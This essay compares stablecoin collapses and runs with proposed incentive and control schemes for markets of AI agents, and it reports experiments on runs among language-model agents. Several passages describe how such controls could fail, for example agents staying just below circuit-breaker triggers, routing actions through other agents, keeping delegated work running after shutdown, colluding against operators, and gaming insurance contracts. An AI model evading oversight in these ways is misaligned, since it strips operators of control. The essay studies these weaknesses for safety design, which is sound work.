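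Binance also began to include redemption prices in the index it uses to value such collateral, and set a soft minimum for USDe. These changes protect borrowers when the market price is wrong, but can expose lenders to losses if the coin really loses value. *When the Peg Breaks* (Li and Xu, 2026) studied lending services that value a coin at its official price regardless of its market price. Suppose a coin sells for 50 cents but a service still values it at $1 and lends 90% of that. Anyone can buy the coin for 50 cents, borrow 90 cents against it and never repay. The 40-cent profit comes from the people who funded the loan, who may never have owned the coin.

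This happened to the coin USR in March 2026, after an attacker used a stolen key to create it in large numbers. Once the price had fallen far enough to make the trade profitable, traders borrowed $9.07 million against USR and related tokens, and lenders lost $8.55 million. Following the market price can instead harm borrowers. In March 2023, the lending service Aave tracked USDC down to about 88 cents and sold the collateral of borrowers whose coins were worth a dollar again two days later.

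Automatic penalties for AI agents would involve the same choice. If penalties are applied instantly based on a noisy measure of safety, careful agents will be punished in a false alarm, but filtering out bad readings gives careless agents time to profit. This is an inference from lending markets, but the problem would arise wherever a rule relies on a measurement.

### A loss that grew on its way through the market

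xUSD was a dollar coin in name, though it worked more like a share in an investment fund. Users deposited USDC with Stream Finance, which tried to earn a return by lending and trading, partly through outside managers. On 3 November 2025, one manager disclosed a loss of about $93 million. Stream suspended deposits and withdrawals and hired lawyers to investigate, as The Block's *Stream Finance halts withdrawals and deposits after $93 million loss disclosed* (2025) reported. The coin was at 53 cents soon after midnight in New York and later fell to 6 cents.

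Li and Xu put the total cost at $256.4 million, almost three times the loss that Stream had announced. About 90% of it fell on people who had lent money against xUSD. Much of that lending predated the collapse. Stream could create xUSD at will, and a single address linked to the project had borrowed $32 million in one market against newly created xUSD. The busiest hour of borrowing came almost 11 days before the price moved.

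Neither incentives nor a backstop rescued xUSD. Buying it at a discount was risky because nobody could redeem it and the reserves had lost money. Li and Xu found no sign that holders had been compensated by September 2026.

### USD1 and its issuer's loan

World Liberty Financial, a crypto company partly owned by an entity affiliated with President Donald Trump and his family, has a stablecoin, USD1, and a second token, WLFI, which gives holders votes in the project. WLFI fell from $0.035 late on Friday, 27 November 2026, to $0.017 by midday on Saturday (CBS News, *Trump-backed World Liberty Financial's crypto token continues to slide Monday*, 2026). USD1 briefly fell to 94 cents and then recovered to about 99.8 cents (Randall, *Trump-linked crypto token WLFI crashes 50% in weekend rout*, 2026).

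Only approved customers can exchange USD1 for dollars with World Liberty's partner, BitGo. *Trump's crypto company scrambles to save a loan* (White, 2026) explains that other holders had to sell on the open market, and that some accepted a loss of up to 6% to leave at once. Trading firms bought the discounted coins, redeemed them for $1 each and kept the difference. The number of coins in circulation fell by about $250 million in a day, which suggests that large redemptions were going through. This was the clearest case of incentives supporting a stablecoin's price, but they worked because traders could collect real dollars, whereas the same trade on Terra paid out in LUNA.

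World Liberty had meanwhile used about 5 billion WLFI as collateral for a $75 million loan, mostly in USD1, from the lending service Dolomite. This backing was endogenous because WLFI's value depends on confidence in World Liberty. When WLFI fell, the company sold most of its remaining ether and pledged another billion WLFI to keep the loan safe. People who had lent USD1 on Dolomite could not get it back, because borrowers had taken all of the roughly $105 million there. World Liberty had borrowed about 30% of it. In a single weekend, USD1, which had outside reserves, recovered through ordinary trading, but World Liberty had to add outside assets to support the loan backed by its own token.

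### Easy redemption and the risk of a run

USD1 might have stayed closer to $1 if more people could have redeemed it directly. Ma, Zeng and Zhang (2023), in *Stablecoin Runs and the Centralization of Arbitrage*, argue that wider access has a drawback. They found that in an average month only six parties redeemed Tether's coin with its issuer, compared with 521 for USDC.

When many arbitrageurs compete, a worried holder can sell at almost $1 even while others are selling. When there are only a few, heavy selling pushes the price down, and the discount discourages further selling. Suppose a holder expects a coin to be worth 97 cents after a wave of redemptions, because the issuer will have to sell some reserves cheaply. She should sell if she can get 99.9 cents now, but hold if the price has already dropped to 95 cents. Easy arbitrage therefore keeps the price steadier from day to day but strengthens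 the incentive to run when holders doubt the reserves.

USDC's fall is consistent with this argument. With banks closed for the weekend, the price could fall a long way, but holders could not drain Circle's reserves before the authorities acted. The trade-off matters less if the issuer can sell its reserves quickly without a loss, because holders who redeem early then cause no losses for the rest. An operator deciding whether to let AI agents withdraw their stakes instantly would face a similar trade-off, unless every stake was fully covered.

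### News about reserves

*Public Information and Stablecoin Runs* (Ahmed, Aldasoro and Duley, 2024) uses a global game of the kind Morris and Shin described to study disclosure. In the model, a coin survives small shocks but can fail after one large piece of public bad news. More disclosure can raise or lower the risk of a run, depending on what holders already believe about the reserves and how much it costs them to convert their coins.

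Circle's announcement in March 2023 could have either calmed or alarmed USDC holders. Circle disclosed that at least 92% of the reserves were held outside Silicon Valley Bank, which should have reassured anyone who feared a larger exposure. But holders also all learned at the same moment that some of the reserves were at the failed bank, and USDC fell sharply.

Sometimes holders run because a source of information disappears. In June 2026, the firm that vouched for the reserves of the stablecoin msUSD stopped doing so, and the price fell to about 16 cents. Li and Xu class this as a failure of verification, separate from a proven loss of reserves. Seventy hours before the price fell, lenders had already emptied a market that accepted msUSD as collateral. The run then spread to other funds under the same manager, which together lost 65% of their deposits within ten days, although only one had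 any exposure to msUSD.

A change in redemption terms can have a similar effect. In January 2025, the issuer of USD0++ announced that it would pay less than $1 to holders who redeemed early. The coin fell to about 91 cents, and lenders withdrew $401.8 million from related markets. Unlike with the exchange-rate rule that d'Avernas and colleagues describe, holders did not know about this change in advance.

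Audited figures don't guarantee a market price either. CryptoSlate (2026) cites an accountant's report that USD1 had $5,066,522,467 of assets against 5,066,501,777 coins on 31 January 2026, a surplus of about $21,000. Ten months later, World Liberty said the reserves were unaffected and the coin was still fully backed. The quick recovery supports that statement, but traders probably learned more from being able to redeem.

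### How far the cases can be compared

These six episodes are well known because they were dramatic, so they are a poor guide to how often coins fail. A better guide is Li and Xu's study of 347 pegged coins that had each been worth more than $10 million at their peak. Between August 2023 and August 2026, 34 of them fell at least 3% below their pegs for six hours or more. Those 34 were about a tenth of the coins but only 2.1% of the combined peak value, so the largest coins rarely failed. The six-hour minimum excludes episodes as short as USDe's.

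Coins with different designs also faced different shocks. Iron and UST relied partly or wholly on their own tokens, and each suffered a crash in that token. USDC relied on dollars and faced a loss of at most 8% of its reserves. No one knows what would have happened to USDC if half of its reserves had been in doubt and the authorities had not intervened. The two versions of Iron come closest to a controlled comparison, but they had the same design and faced different shocks, so comparing them can't show whether a better design would have survived.

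Incentives explain only some of the damage. Li and Xu count $686.8 million of losses in the 15 episodes where lending services overvalued a falling coin. About 41% of that came from two cases in which attackers exploited a stolen key and a forged message to create coins without backing. No reward for honest trading would have stopped them. Some failures among AI agents may likewise begin with a security flaw and only later become a problem of confidence.

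### Rules in the United States and the European Union

U.S. and EU lawmakers have both relied more on reserves than on trading incentives. The U.S. GENIUS Act requires issuers of payment stablecoins to hold at least $1 of reserves for each $1 of coins, in cash, bank deposits, short-term government debt and a few similar assets. Issuers must publish the composition of their reserves every month, and an accounting firm must examine the figures. The Act also bars issuers from paying interest to holders. It became law in July 2025, and its main rules take effect by 18 January 2027.

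A coin like UST could not meet that reserve requirement. But the Act covers coins whose issuer must redeem them for a fixed amount of money, so a coin without that obligation may fall outside it. Congress ordered the Treasury study of endogenously backed coins instead of banning them outright.

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied to stablecoins since June 2024. The issuer of a coin pegged to a single official currency must redeem it at face value at any time, and neither issuers nor crypto service providers may pay interest on it. The rules apply however a coin tries to hold its value, including by algorithm.

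MiCA also requires such issuers to keep at least 30% of the money they receive in bank deposits, or 60% if regulators class the coin as significant. Deposits are easy to withdraw in normal times, but they were the part of USDC's reserves that failed in 2023. If a European bank holding these deposits collapsed, the coin's holders could again depend on public authorities deciding to protect large depositors.

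## Incentive-based safety proposals for AI agents

After the stablecoin failures, lawmakers relied mainly on reserves and redemption rights. Researchers who design markets for AI agents have proposed combining incentives with outside controls. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind present the broadest plan in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They think artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of narrower agents that buy skills from one another, so they want safety rules for the market as well as for each agent in it.

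Incentives are attractive mainly because they require little knowledge of what an agent is trying to achieve. A market operator usually can't inspect another company's model, but it can record what that company's agents do and charge them for it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that regulating visible transactions may be easier than aligning an opaque internal process. Incentives still work only if the agent or its owner cares about losing the money.

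Incentives also apply to agents whose developers never trained them to cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently choose the selfish action in one-off social dilemmas. It adds that more considerate models can help when providers and users choose to deploy them. A market rule, by contrast, applies to every agent that enters the market.

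Few of these schemes are in use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), found that decentralised governance had yet to see real adoption in mainstream AI. Payment systems for agents have been adopted faster. According to *ClawCoin* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026), x402, a system that lets software pay for online services in stablecoins, handled millions of transactions between agents within months of its launch.

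### Charges, stakes and inspections

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes making agents pay for the harm they do to others. Suppose many agents share a database and one of them fills it with near-copies of existing entries, which makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate. The operator would charge a fee for each new entry, and the fee would be higher the more the entry resembled existing ones.

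Because safety checks cost money, careless agents can also undercut careful ones if clients can't tell them apart. The proposed remedy is a safety certificate that lets careful agents charge more. In the repair market, a check costs $5, so clients would have to pay at least $5 more for a certified repair. They would presumably do so only while they trusted the certificates, so this reward is partly endogenous.

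Before a high-consequence task, an agent would also deposit a stake. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the stake would go to an insurance pool or to whoever the agent had harmed. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests using computing time as the deposit, or withholding an agent's pay until someone has verified its work. Computing time has buyers outside the market, so it is closer to exogenous backing than a token the market issues.

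A stake deters an agent only if someone is likely to notice the violation. If the detection rate is close to zero, no affordable stake is large enough. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing agent economies, assigns a different detection rate to each type of check. Comparing digital fingerprints of files catches nearly every agent that swaps one output for another, but almost none that produce a correctly formatted answer with a subtly wrong meaning. Having several agents repeat the work catches 33–67% of those wrong answers, and human review catches 70–90%.

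Some designs also pay the auditors, so monitoring depends on incentives as well. In *TRUST* (2025), a system for auditing the reasoning of language models, auditors earn money for correct votes and may lose money for incorrect ones, with a higher risk of loss for those with poor records. If auditors expected a system to judge their votes against the majority, they might try to predict the majority and skip the audit.

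### Reputation and access to future trade

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much of the same DeepMind team, deals more fully with reputation. It proposes signed digital credentials that record, for example, an agent's completed sales. A regulator could revoke the credentials of an agent that broke the rules and exclude it from the market. This is meant to make good standing worth more than anything the agent could gain by deceit, as in a repeated game. Losing access to trade can be a strong threat. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites an experiment in which cooperation rose from 19% to 85% when agents could cut ties with defectors.

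But a good reputation also gives an agent more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation attracts business. In each round, the agent can serve clients honestly for a fee, or take some of their money and start again with a damaged reputation or a new name.

Suppose an agent could steal half of the money it handles, the honest fee is 5%, and starting again after a theft costs $10. An agent that handles $10 would lose $5 by stealing, so honesty is better even if the agent ignores the future. An agent that handles $100 would make $40 by stealing and only $5 by honest work. It stays honest only if its reputation is worth at least $35 in future business.

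A stake reduces this temptation. If holding a stake costs the agent 2% of the stake's value each round, Gatta and colleagues' formula gives a break-even stake of about 36% of the money handled, leaving aside future business and the cost of good work. At that stake, stealing brings in $4 and honesty about $4.28. In the model, a thief always forfeits the stake. If thieves escaped forfeiture half the time, the stake would have to be about twice as large. Larger stakes also make honest work less profitable, so agents may put less effort into it.

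Reputation works worst where agents can easily get new names. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum network, gives each agent a public record, but Gatta and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't tie this record to an accountable person. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes requiring each agent to have a verified legal owner, so that the owner couldn't escape a penalty by replacing the agent with a copy.

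### Insurance charges

In *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) designs a contract that gives an operator an incentive to limit risk by charging a toll for each risky action its agents take. The operator also commits a reserve budget. If that budget can't support an action, a software gate enforces the limit by replacing the action with a safer one or referring it to a person.

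Chen lists five ways for an operator to game such a contract:

- splitting one risky action into several smaller ones
- choosing the "safe" alternative after seeing the toll
- spreading actions across separate accounts
- using a model whose faulty instructions never reach the gate
- insuring one model and deploying another

An operator can pay less by splitting an action between accounts if tolls rise faster than the amount at risk. Suppose the toll is $10 on an action that risks $100 and $2.50 on one that risks $50. Splitting the $100 action between two accounts halves the toll to $5. Chen's contract prevents this by adding together all accounts under common control.

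Invalid instructions are a less obvious loophole. In one of Chen's tests, the model Kimi-K2.5 produced them about 36% of the time. An insurer that counted these as safe outcomes would charge nothing for them, so an unreliable model would look safer and cost less to insure. Chen proposes a fee for each failure at least as large as the average toll on a successful action. The insurer can set this fee without knowing what the operator earns from successes or loses from failures.

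Chen warns that "Strategy-proofness is not safety." Even if an operator has no way to game the contract, an attacker may still trick the operator's agent into doing harm. Insurance could also fail when many agents do damage at once. If a fault in one model caused a thousand insured agents to harm their clients, the claims would arrive together, and a private insurer might not have the reserves to pay them.

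### Controls that don't rely on rewards

*Distributional AGI Safety* combines these incentives with direct controls. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if, for example, transactions between agents suddenly surged. Access limits would let an agent registered as a data analyst use only the tools and databases for that role. Authorised overseers could shut an agent down, and gateways would separate the market from the open internet and the ordinary financial system.

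| Arrangement | Type | How it could fail in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Incentive | Clients stop paying extra for certified agents |
| Reputation and future trade | Incentive | Clients leave, so good standing is worth less |
| Stake | Either, depending on its backing and who inspects | The stake loses value, or inspections stop |
| Insurance charge | Incentive | Simultaneous claims exhaust the insurer |
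| Circuit breaker | Enforcement | Agents learn to stay just below the trigger |
| Access limits | Enforcement | An agent gets another agent to act for it |
| Shutdown | Enforcement | Work that the agent delegated keeps running |

*Distributional AGI Safety* recommends keeping the exact triggers secret to stop agents from staying just below them. In the stablecoin models, however, a rule prevents a run only if holders know about it beforehand. An operator could perhaps publish what happens after a trigger, including how agents get their stakes back, and hide only the measurements that set it off.

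Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture these controls. Their plan relies on several layers of defence whose failures are largely unrelated. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) suggests strong cryptographic guarantees for high-stakes autonomous work and reputation or bonds for lower-risk assistants. This seems sensible, because taking an agent's stake doesn't undo the harm it has done.

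### When a stake stops deterring

The following calculation uses invented numbers. Its link between stakes and stablecoins is an inference from the stablecoin models, not a result from any of these proposals.

An agent has posted a stake worth 100 and could gain 20 by cheating. Outside inspectors catch half of all cheats. The expected loss from cheating is 0.5 × 100 = 50, which is more than 20, so the agent complies.

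Now suppose the stake is in a token that the agents' own market issues, and its value falls in proportion to the share *x* of agents that comply. The expected loss becomes 50*x*, which reaches 20 only if *x* is at least 0.40. If the agents also monitor one another, and only compliant agents do so properly, the chance of detection falls to 0.5*x*. The expected loss is then

0.5*x* × 100*x* = 50*x*²,

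which reaches 20 only if *x* is at least about 0.63.

| Stake and monitoring | Expected loss from cheating | Share that must comply to deter a gain of 20 | Largest gain deterred if agents are slightly unsure of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars, outside inspectors | 50 | None | 50 |
| Market's own token, outside inspectors | 50*x* | 40% | 25 |
| Dollars, peer monitoring | 50*x* | 40% | 25 |
| Market's own token, peer monitoring | 50*x*² | 63% | About 17 |

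Suppose a faulty update makes 40% of the agents cheat. With token stakes and outside inspectors, the other agents keep complying because cheating carries an expected loss of 30, which exceeds the gain of 20. If the agents monitor each other instead, the expected loss is only 18, so the rest do better by cheating too. If stress raises the gain to 30, the share of agents that must comply to keep the others complying rises to 60% with outside inspectors and about 77% with peer monitoring. Dollar stakes with outside inspectors still deter every agent at that gain, but deter none once the gain exceeds 50.

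The last column of the table applies Morris and Shin's rule, which averages the expected loss over every possible share of compliant agents. With token stakes and peer monitoring, the average is about 17, so agents that are slightly unsure of the gain from cheating would cheat when that gain is about 20.

The first row has no threshold because complying is an agent's best choice whatever the others do. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) contrasts such rules with weaker ones, under which an agent's best choice depends on what it believes about the others. A dollar stake with outside inspectors therefore counts as enforcement.

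The stake doesn't have to be entirely exogenous. With outside inspectors, 40 in dollars is enough to deter a gain of 20, even if the remaining 60 is in a token that becomes worthless. But if peers do all the monitoring and have stopped, the expected loss is zero, however large the dollar stake is.

The assumption that the token's value falls in proportion to compliance could be wrong in either direction. LUNA lost nearly all its value while many people still held UST, and traders might sell an agent token merely because they expected violations. Peer monitoring might instead improve as compliance falls if monitors keep part of the stakes they help confiscate, because they would earn more when more agents cheat. But if the stakes are held in the falling token, the monitors' share may be worth too little to attract them.

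*Virtual Agent Economies* considers giving agents their own currency, partly to stop a crisis among them from spreading to the human economy. But the value of stakes in that currency would depend on the agents' own market unless something outside that market backed the currency.

*ClawCoin* is a rare proposal that draws directly on stablecoin failures, citing the collapses of Terra and Iron as reasons to back its agent currency with collateral. The token's value tracks the cost of running AI models, and holders can redeem it for that value. The system limits how quickly they can redeem it and pauses automatically if its reserves fall too low.

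Even with these protections, reserves can fall short if the cost of running models rises. Suppose the system holds $110 in reserve against tokens worth $100, and that cost rises by 25%. The system now owes $125, so its reserves cover only 88% of the tokens. The designers recognise that rising costs could strain redemptions, and they limit how fast the index can move. Pausing redemptions would protect the remaining reserves but could alarm holders who had not yet tried to redeem.

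### How far agents resemble coin holders

The comparison with stablecoins best supports the claim that a penalty weakens if its value depends on the behaviour it is meant to secure. It is much less useful for predicting how quickly or how often a group of agents would fail, because agents differ from coin holders in several ways.

| | Stablecoin holders | AI agents | Likely effect on stability |
|---|---|---|---|
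| Variety | Different skills and information | Possibly copies of one model | Lower |
| Speed | Hours or days | Possibly seconds | Lower, unless controls are automatic |
| Motives | Mostly financial | Payoffs and trained dispositions | Higher if the dispositions favour safety |
| Outside control | Little power to stop holders from selling | Operators can stop their agents | Higher |
| Warning signs | A public price | No single price for safety | Unclear |

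A shared model weakens several defences at once. If the agents that repeat a task all run on the same model, they may make the same mistake and approve one another's work. An AI overseer built on that model may miss the mistake too, so the defences would fail together. Nagaraj and Lee's fleet model describes this kind of shared fault. Tomašev and colleagues note that copies of one model may also conflict less. That could make them better at cooperating, but also at colluding against an operator.

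AI agents can act too fast for people to respond. Hammond and colleagues cite as a warning the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies found that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Fast agents can also correct small errors quickly, so speed does the most damage when agents no longer profit from correcting them. Hammond and colleagues suggest enforced pauses for such systems, and perhaps rules to keep too many models from updating at the same time.

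Their account of destabilising dynamics also shows why a safe equilibrium may not be enough. Agents that learn from one another can cycle between behaviours or change abruptly after a small adjustment. In one study they cite, automated bidders could fail to settle on honest bids, even in auctions designed to make honest bidding best whatever the others did. Learning agents might likewise fail to settle on safe conduct, even with dollar stakes and outside inspectors.

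Trained dispositions could keep compliance from falling too far. If 70% of agents follow the rules whatever the payoffs, compliance stays above even the highest threshold for a gain of 20, so the other 30% also have reason to comply. If only 50% do, the rest could all end up cheating under token stakes and peer monitoring. The protection would also be less secure if the agents that always comply shared a model, since one bad update could change them all.

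The power to stop agents is probably the largest advantage that AI agent systems have over stablecoins. Terra's validators halted its blockchain only after UST had lost most of its value. An operator could suspend an agent before its next action. Stopping the agents is harder when many companies own them, because each company may want to keep its own running while the others stop. Stopping every agent in the repair market would also leave clients without repairs, so an operator might hesitate for too long.

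When UST's price fell, everyone could see at the same time that others were leaving. The safety of AI agents has no public price, so agents may have no such signal to coordinate a sudden change. But without one, their operators could also overlook a slow decline in safety until it caused an accident.

### What contracts leave out

Even with a well-funded stake, an agent can be punished only for what the rules cover. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, 2018) compares an AI system's objective to an incomplete contract, because designers can't specify the right behaviour for every situation. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the rules that govern groups of agents.

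In the paper's opening example, two firms use AI agents to build software together. A contract can forbid an agent from contributing nothing, but if neither firm can verify effort, both agents may still do as little as the contract allows. The result is better than with no contract, but worse than if both agents had worked hard.

The general argument is that a contract can fail when it doesn't distinguish between situations that call for different actions. Suppose two agents should share some data half the time and withhold it the other half, and the group gains 10 from the right choice and nothing from the wrong one. If the contract can't distinguish the two cases, a rule that always requires sharing produces an average gain of 5 instead of 10. Letting the agents choose doesn't help if they always earn more by sharing.

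In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang and colleagues define the cooperation gap as the average shortfall from the best possible result. They prove that the gap is positive for every mechanism in the class they study, where a mechanism can include fines, bonuses, restrictions and recommendations. But the proof assumes that each of these mechanisms leaves some situations in which the best outcome is not an equilibrium for self-interested agents. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the result's relevance depends on how often the assumption holds. They accept that it fails if a contract can cover every relevant circumstance, which they regard as unrealistic, or if the designer can make unlimited payments conditional on the right outcome. The conference abstract says that no "common" mechanism can close the gap, whereas the earlier version said "realistic".

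A contract can also fall short on welfare without being unsafe. The contract between the two firms still prevents outright defection, although it can't secure full effort. Incentives may be enough if inspectors can observe the dangerous actions. They are least reliable where harm comes from something inspectors can't detect, such as the subtly wrong answers that fingerprint checks miss.

To test the theory, Huang and colleagues ran 27,000 one-off games with five language models. They told some models to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's. In a prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, the selfish models averaged 39% on a measure of group welfare under software-enforced contracts, while the prosocial models scored almost 100%. Without hidden effort, the difference shrank to 16 points and was not statistically significant.

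The prosocial models' score is less impressive because their instructions told them to pursue almost exactly what the researchers measured. The models given neither prosocial nor selfish instructions are more informative about ordinary use. They averaged 9% without a contract and 87% with an enforced one. They also reached 89% with an agreement that nobody enforced, which suggests that discussing and approving the terms helped them more than enforcement did. Enforcement clearly mattered for the selfish models, which scored only 10% under unenforced agreements.

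Huang and colleagues also ran a fishing game in which agents shared a pond over several months. Selfish agents tried to exceed the agreed catch in 39% of rounds when nothing enforced the limit, and still tried in 28% when software blocked any excess. Under the enforced contracts, models often set limits far below what the pond could sustain, and they renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which the contract was clearly inefficient.

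Goodwill among agents may be too scarce or fragile to rely on. In tests without a contract or special instructions, every model except GPT-4o, four of the five, behaved as if it gave little or no weight to others' welfare. Huang and colleagues also warn that even one selfish agent can cause a prosocial group to collapse. They suggest that agents might inspect one another's code for prosociality before agreeing to work together. This would be hard to do reliably with language models, because an agent may be able to read another's instruction to be considerate without being able to tell how the model will respond to it.

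## Experiments on runs among AI agents

A group of AI agents can fail even if none of them tries to exploit the others, because each may rush to protect itself when it expects the rest to leave. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested for this with FRAIL, a set of three simulated financial games. They ran each game with seven language models and gave each model five trials under every set of rules. Copies of a single model played all the parts in a trial.

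### A bank with fifteen depositors

In the first game, 15 depositors have 15 units of money in a bank and decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. A depositor who withdraws gets 1 per unit, and one who stays to the end gets 1.114 if the bank survives. The bank holds only 1.125 in cash. Once the cash is gone, it must sell long-term assets for 0.85, although they would have paid 1.131 at the end.

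Each unit withdrawn after that point costs the bank 1.33 in future asset value but cancels a debt of only 1.114. The bank starts with a surplus of about 1.47, so it becomes insolvent once withdrawals pass 8.48 units, or 57% of deposits. Depositors can't talk to one another, and they see the bank's accounts only as of the end of the previous round.

If everyone had stayed, the bank would have paid them all in full with interest. It failed in 27 of 35 trials, or 77%.

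The second game has eight creditors and one borrower. The loans fall due in stages from the first round, but the borrower's assets do not start to mature until the fourth. A creditor whose loan is due can renew it or demand repayment. The borrower defaulted in 29 of 35 trials (83%), and 26 of those defaults came before any asset had matured.

In the third game, a project launches if 15 backers pledge at least 14 units between them. It launched in 27 of 35 trials. Hesitation does less harm here than in a bank run, where a nervous depositor who withdraws weakens the bank for those who remain. A backer who waits can still pledge later, and a failed project refunds everyone.

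### Three kinds of commitment

Fu and colleagues then let agents give up their freedom to leave in three ways. In the bank game, the bank could offer depositors a bonus for staying, payable only if the bank survived. It could instead ask them to sign an unpaid agreement, which they could leave with one round's notice. Depositors could also form a coalition, in which members saw one another's balances and needed three rounds to leave. The other two games had equivalent arrangements.

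| Arrangement | Bank failures | Debt defaults | Projects not launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 of 35 (77%) | 29 of 35 (83%) | 8 of 35 (23%) |
| Paid commitment | 16 of 35 (46%) | 17 of 35 (49%) | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| Unpaid agreement | 10 of 35 (29%) | 13 of 35 (37%) | 5 of 35 (14%) |
| Coalition | 9 of 35 (26%) | 15 of 35 (43%) | 5 of 35 (14%) |

In the bank game, coalitions succeeded in only one more trial than unpaid agreements, too small a difference to tell which is better. Paying agents to stay clearly helped, but in the bank and debt games it helped less than the unpaid arrangements did. Fu and colleagues point out that promised bonuses add to the bank's debts, so the bank offered them sparingly. Across the three games, about 30% of paid agents committed within the first two rounds, compared with 57% under unpaid agreements and 60% in coalitions.

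Payment may not be the only reason for the difference. Depositors who accepted a bonus could not leave while the commitment lasted, whereas the unpaid arrangements had an exit. Some agents may have refused the bonus because of its stricter terms.

### Why early commitment helped

Trials succeeded 82% of the time when agents committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, and 37% of the time when they committed 10% or less in that period.

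In the bank game, arithmetic explains part of this. If coalition members lock in at least 6.52 of the 15 units (about 43%) and stay, the bank remains solvent even if all other depositors leave, provided it owes no bonuses. Coalitions locked in an average of 6.35 units in the first round alone, so they were close to making a run harmless before one could develop.

Commitment also seems to have calmed depositors who had not joined the coalition. They reported about a 20% chance of withdrawing when there was a coalition, and this rose towards 53% when there was no arrangement. Outsiders learned the coalition's size only if its members voted to announce it, so many may have been reacting just to the low number of withdrawals.

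The comparison doesn't prove that early commitment caused all of the improvement, since a model inclined to trust others will probably both commit early and stay. But even among bank trials with some arrangement, the success rate rose with early commitment, from 58% at the lowest level to 91% at the highest.

### Differences between models

The averages conceal very large differences. This table gives the number of trials, out of five, in which the bank survived.

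| Model | No arrangement | Paid | Agreement | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

(The paper's tables call the second model "GPT-terra". It is an OpenAI language model and has nothing to do with the Terra stablecoin system.)

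With a coalition, the two GPT models almost always failed, and they accounted for all nine failures. The other five models never failed with a coalition, so the average failure rate of 26% does not describe any of the seven. No model was reliable across games. DeepSeek's bank never failed, but its borrower defaulted in every trial unless the creditors formed a coalition. Claude's backers never launched the project unless they were paid.

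With five trials per cell, even zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to 43%. Some results also changed oddly when Fu and colleagues altered the economic conditions. GPT-5.6 Terra's bank failed in all five coalition trials under standard conditions but survived three of five under harsher ones. An operator could not safely use these figures to choose an arrangement for a particular model.

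Differences this large are surprising in a coordination game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 standard games and found that they behaved much alike when the task was to coordinate. But how often they cooperated at a risk to themselves ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Staying in a weak bank involves both coordination and risky cooperation, since a depositor who stays is better off only if enough others stay too.

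### What the rescues do not show

Fu and colleagues chose the games' parameters so that success was possible but failure was likely without coordination. The 77% failure rate therefore applies to a fragile bank and is weak evidence of how often AI agents would cause a run at an ordinary one. The prompt also included a reminder that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk", which could have made depositors more likely to withdraw.

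In an easier version, the bank had more cash and better returns, and by the same arithmetic as before, it could survive withdrawals of about 11.5 units. Four models played this version without any arrangement, and the bank still failed in 17 of 20 trials.

A second limit, more important for incentive-based safety, is that the software enforced the agents' commitments. Agents joined the arrangements voluntarily, perhaps because of the incentives, but if a committed depositor then tried to withdraw, the software set the probability of withdrawal to zero. No version of the experiment let a depositor break its promise and pay a penalty, so the experiment doesn't show that incentives alone can stop a run.

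Another study of coordination, *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), records agents' original choices separately from the actions that others see. That distinction is useful here because a bank with few withdrawals might still have depositors who want to leave and can't. Fu and colleagues excluded committed agents when they measured the wish to withdraw. But their arrangements also gave agents more timely information, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that information from the effect of the lock.

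### Redemptions from a mutual fund

In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) compared agents' behavior with a theoretical benchmark. In their game, 30 agents hold shares in a fund alongside 20 investors who never sell. Redeeming a share pays 1. Staying pays 2θ if nobody redeems, where θ measures the strength of the economy from 0 to 1. The fund must sell $1.25 of assets to raise each $1, so every redemption reduces the payoff for those who stay.

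If θ is 0.6, for example, an agent that stays gets 1.2 if nobody redeems, 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 others do. Redeeming is best whatever the others do when θ is below 0.5, and staying is best whatever they do when θ is above about 0.77. Between those values, there is one equilibrium in which everyone redeems and another in which everyone stays.

Anand and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. The LLM agents were separate copies of DeepSeek's R1, which read a description of the game and reasoned about it. The others used Q-learning, in which a program tries each action many times without being given the rules and keeps a running estimate of the reward from each. They played 500,000 rounds.

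When all the agents knew θ, the Q-learning agents behaved almost identically. They redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was above, as an agent would if it expected each of the others to redeem or stay with equal probability. The LLM agents also chose correctly when one action was always best, but in the range of θ with two equilibria, some redeemed and others stayed.

The LLM agents disagreed even though they had identical prompts and Anand and colleagues had set the model's randomness to zero. To find the cause, the researchers used another language model to classify the agents' written reasoning. Agents stayed if they expected the others to aim for the best joint result. They redeemed if they expected the others to be cautious, treated both actions as equally likely, or prepared for the worst case. Tiny numerical differences between separate calls to the model were apparently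 enough to change its reasoning.

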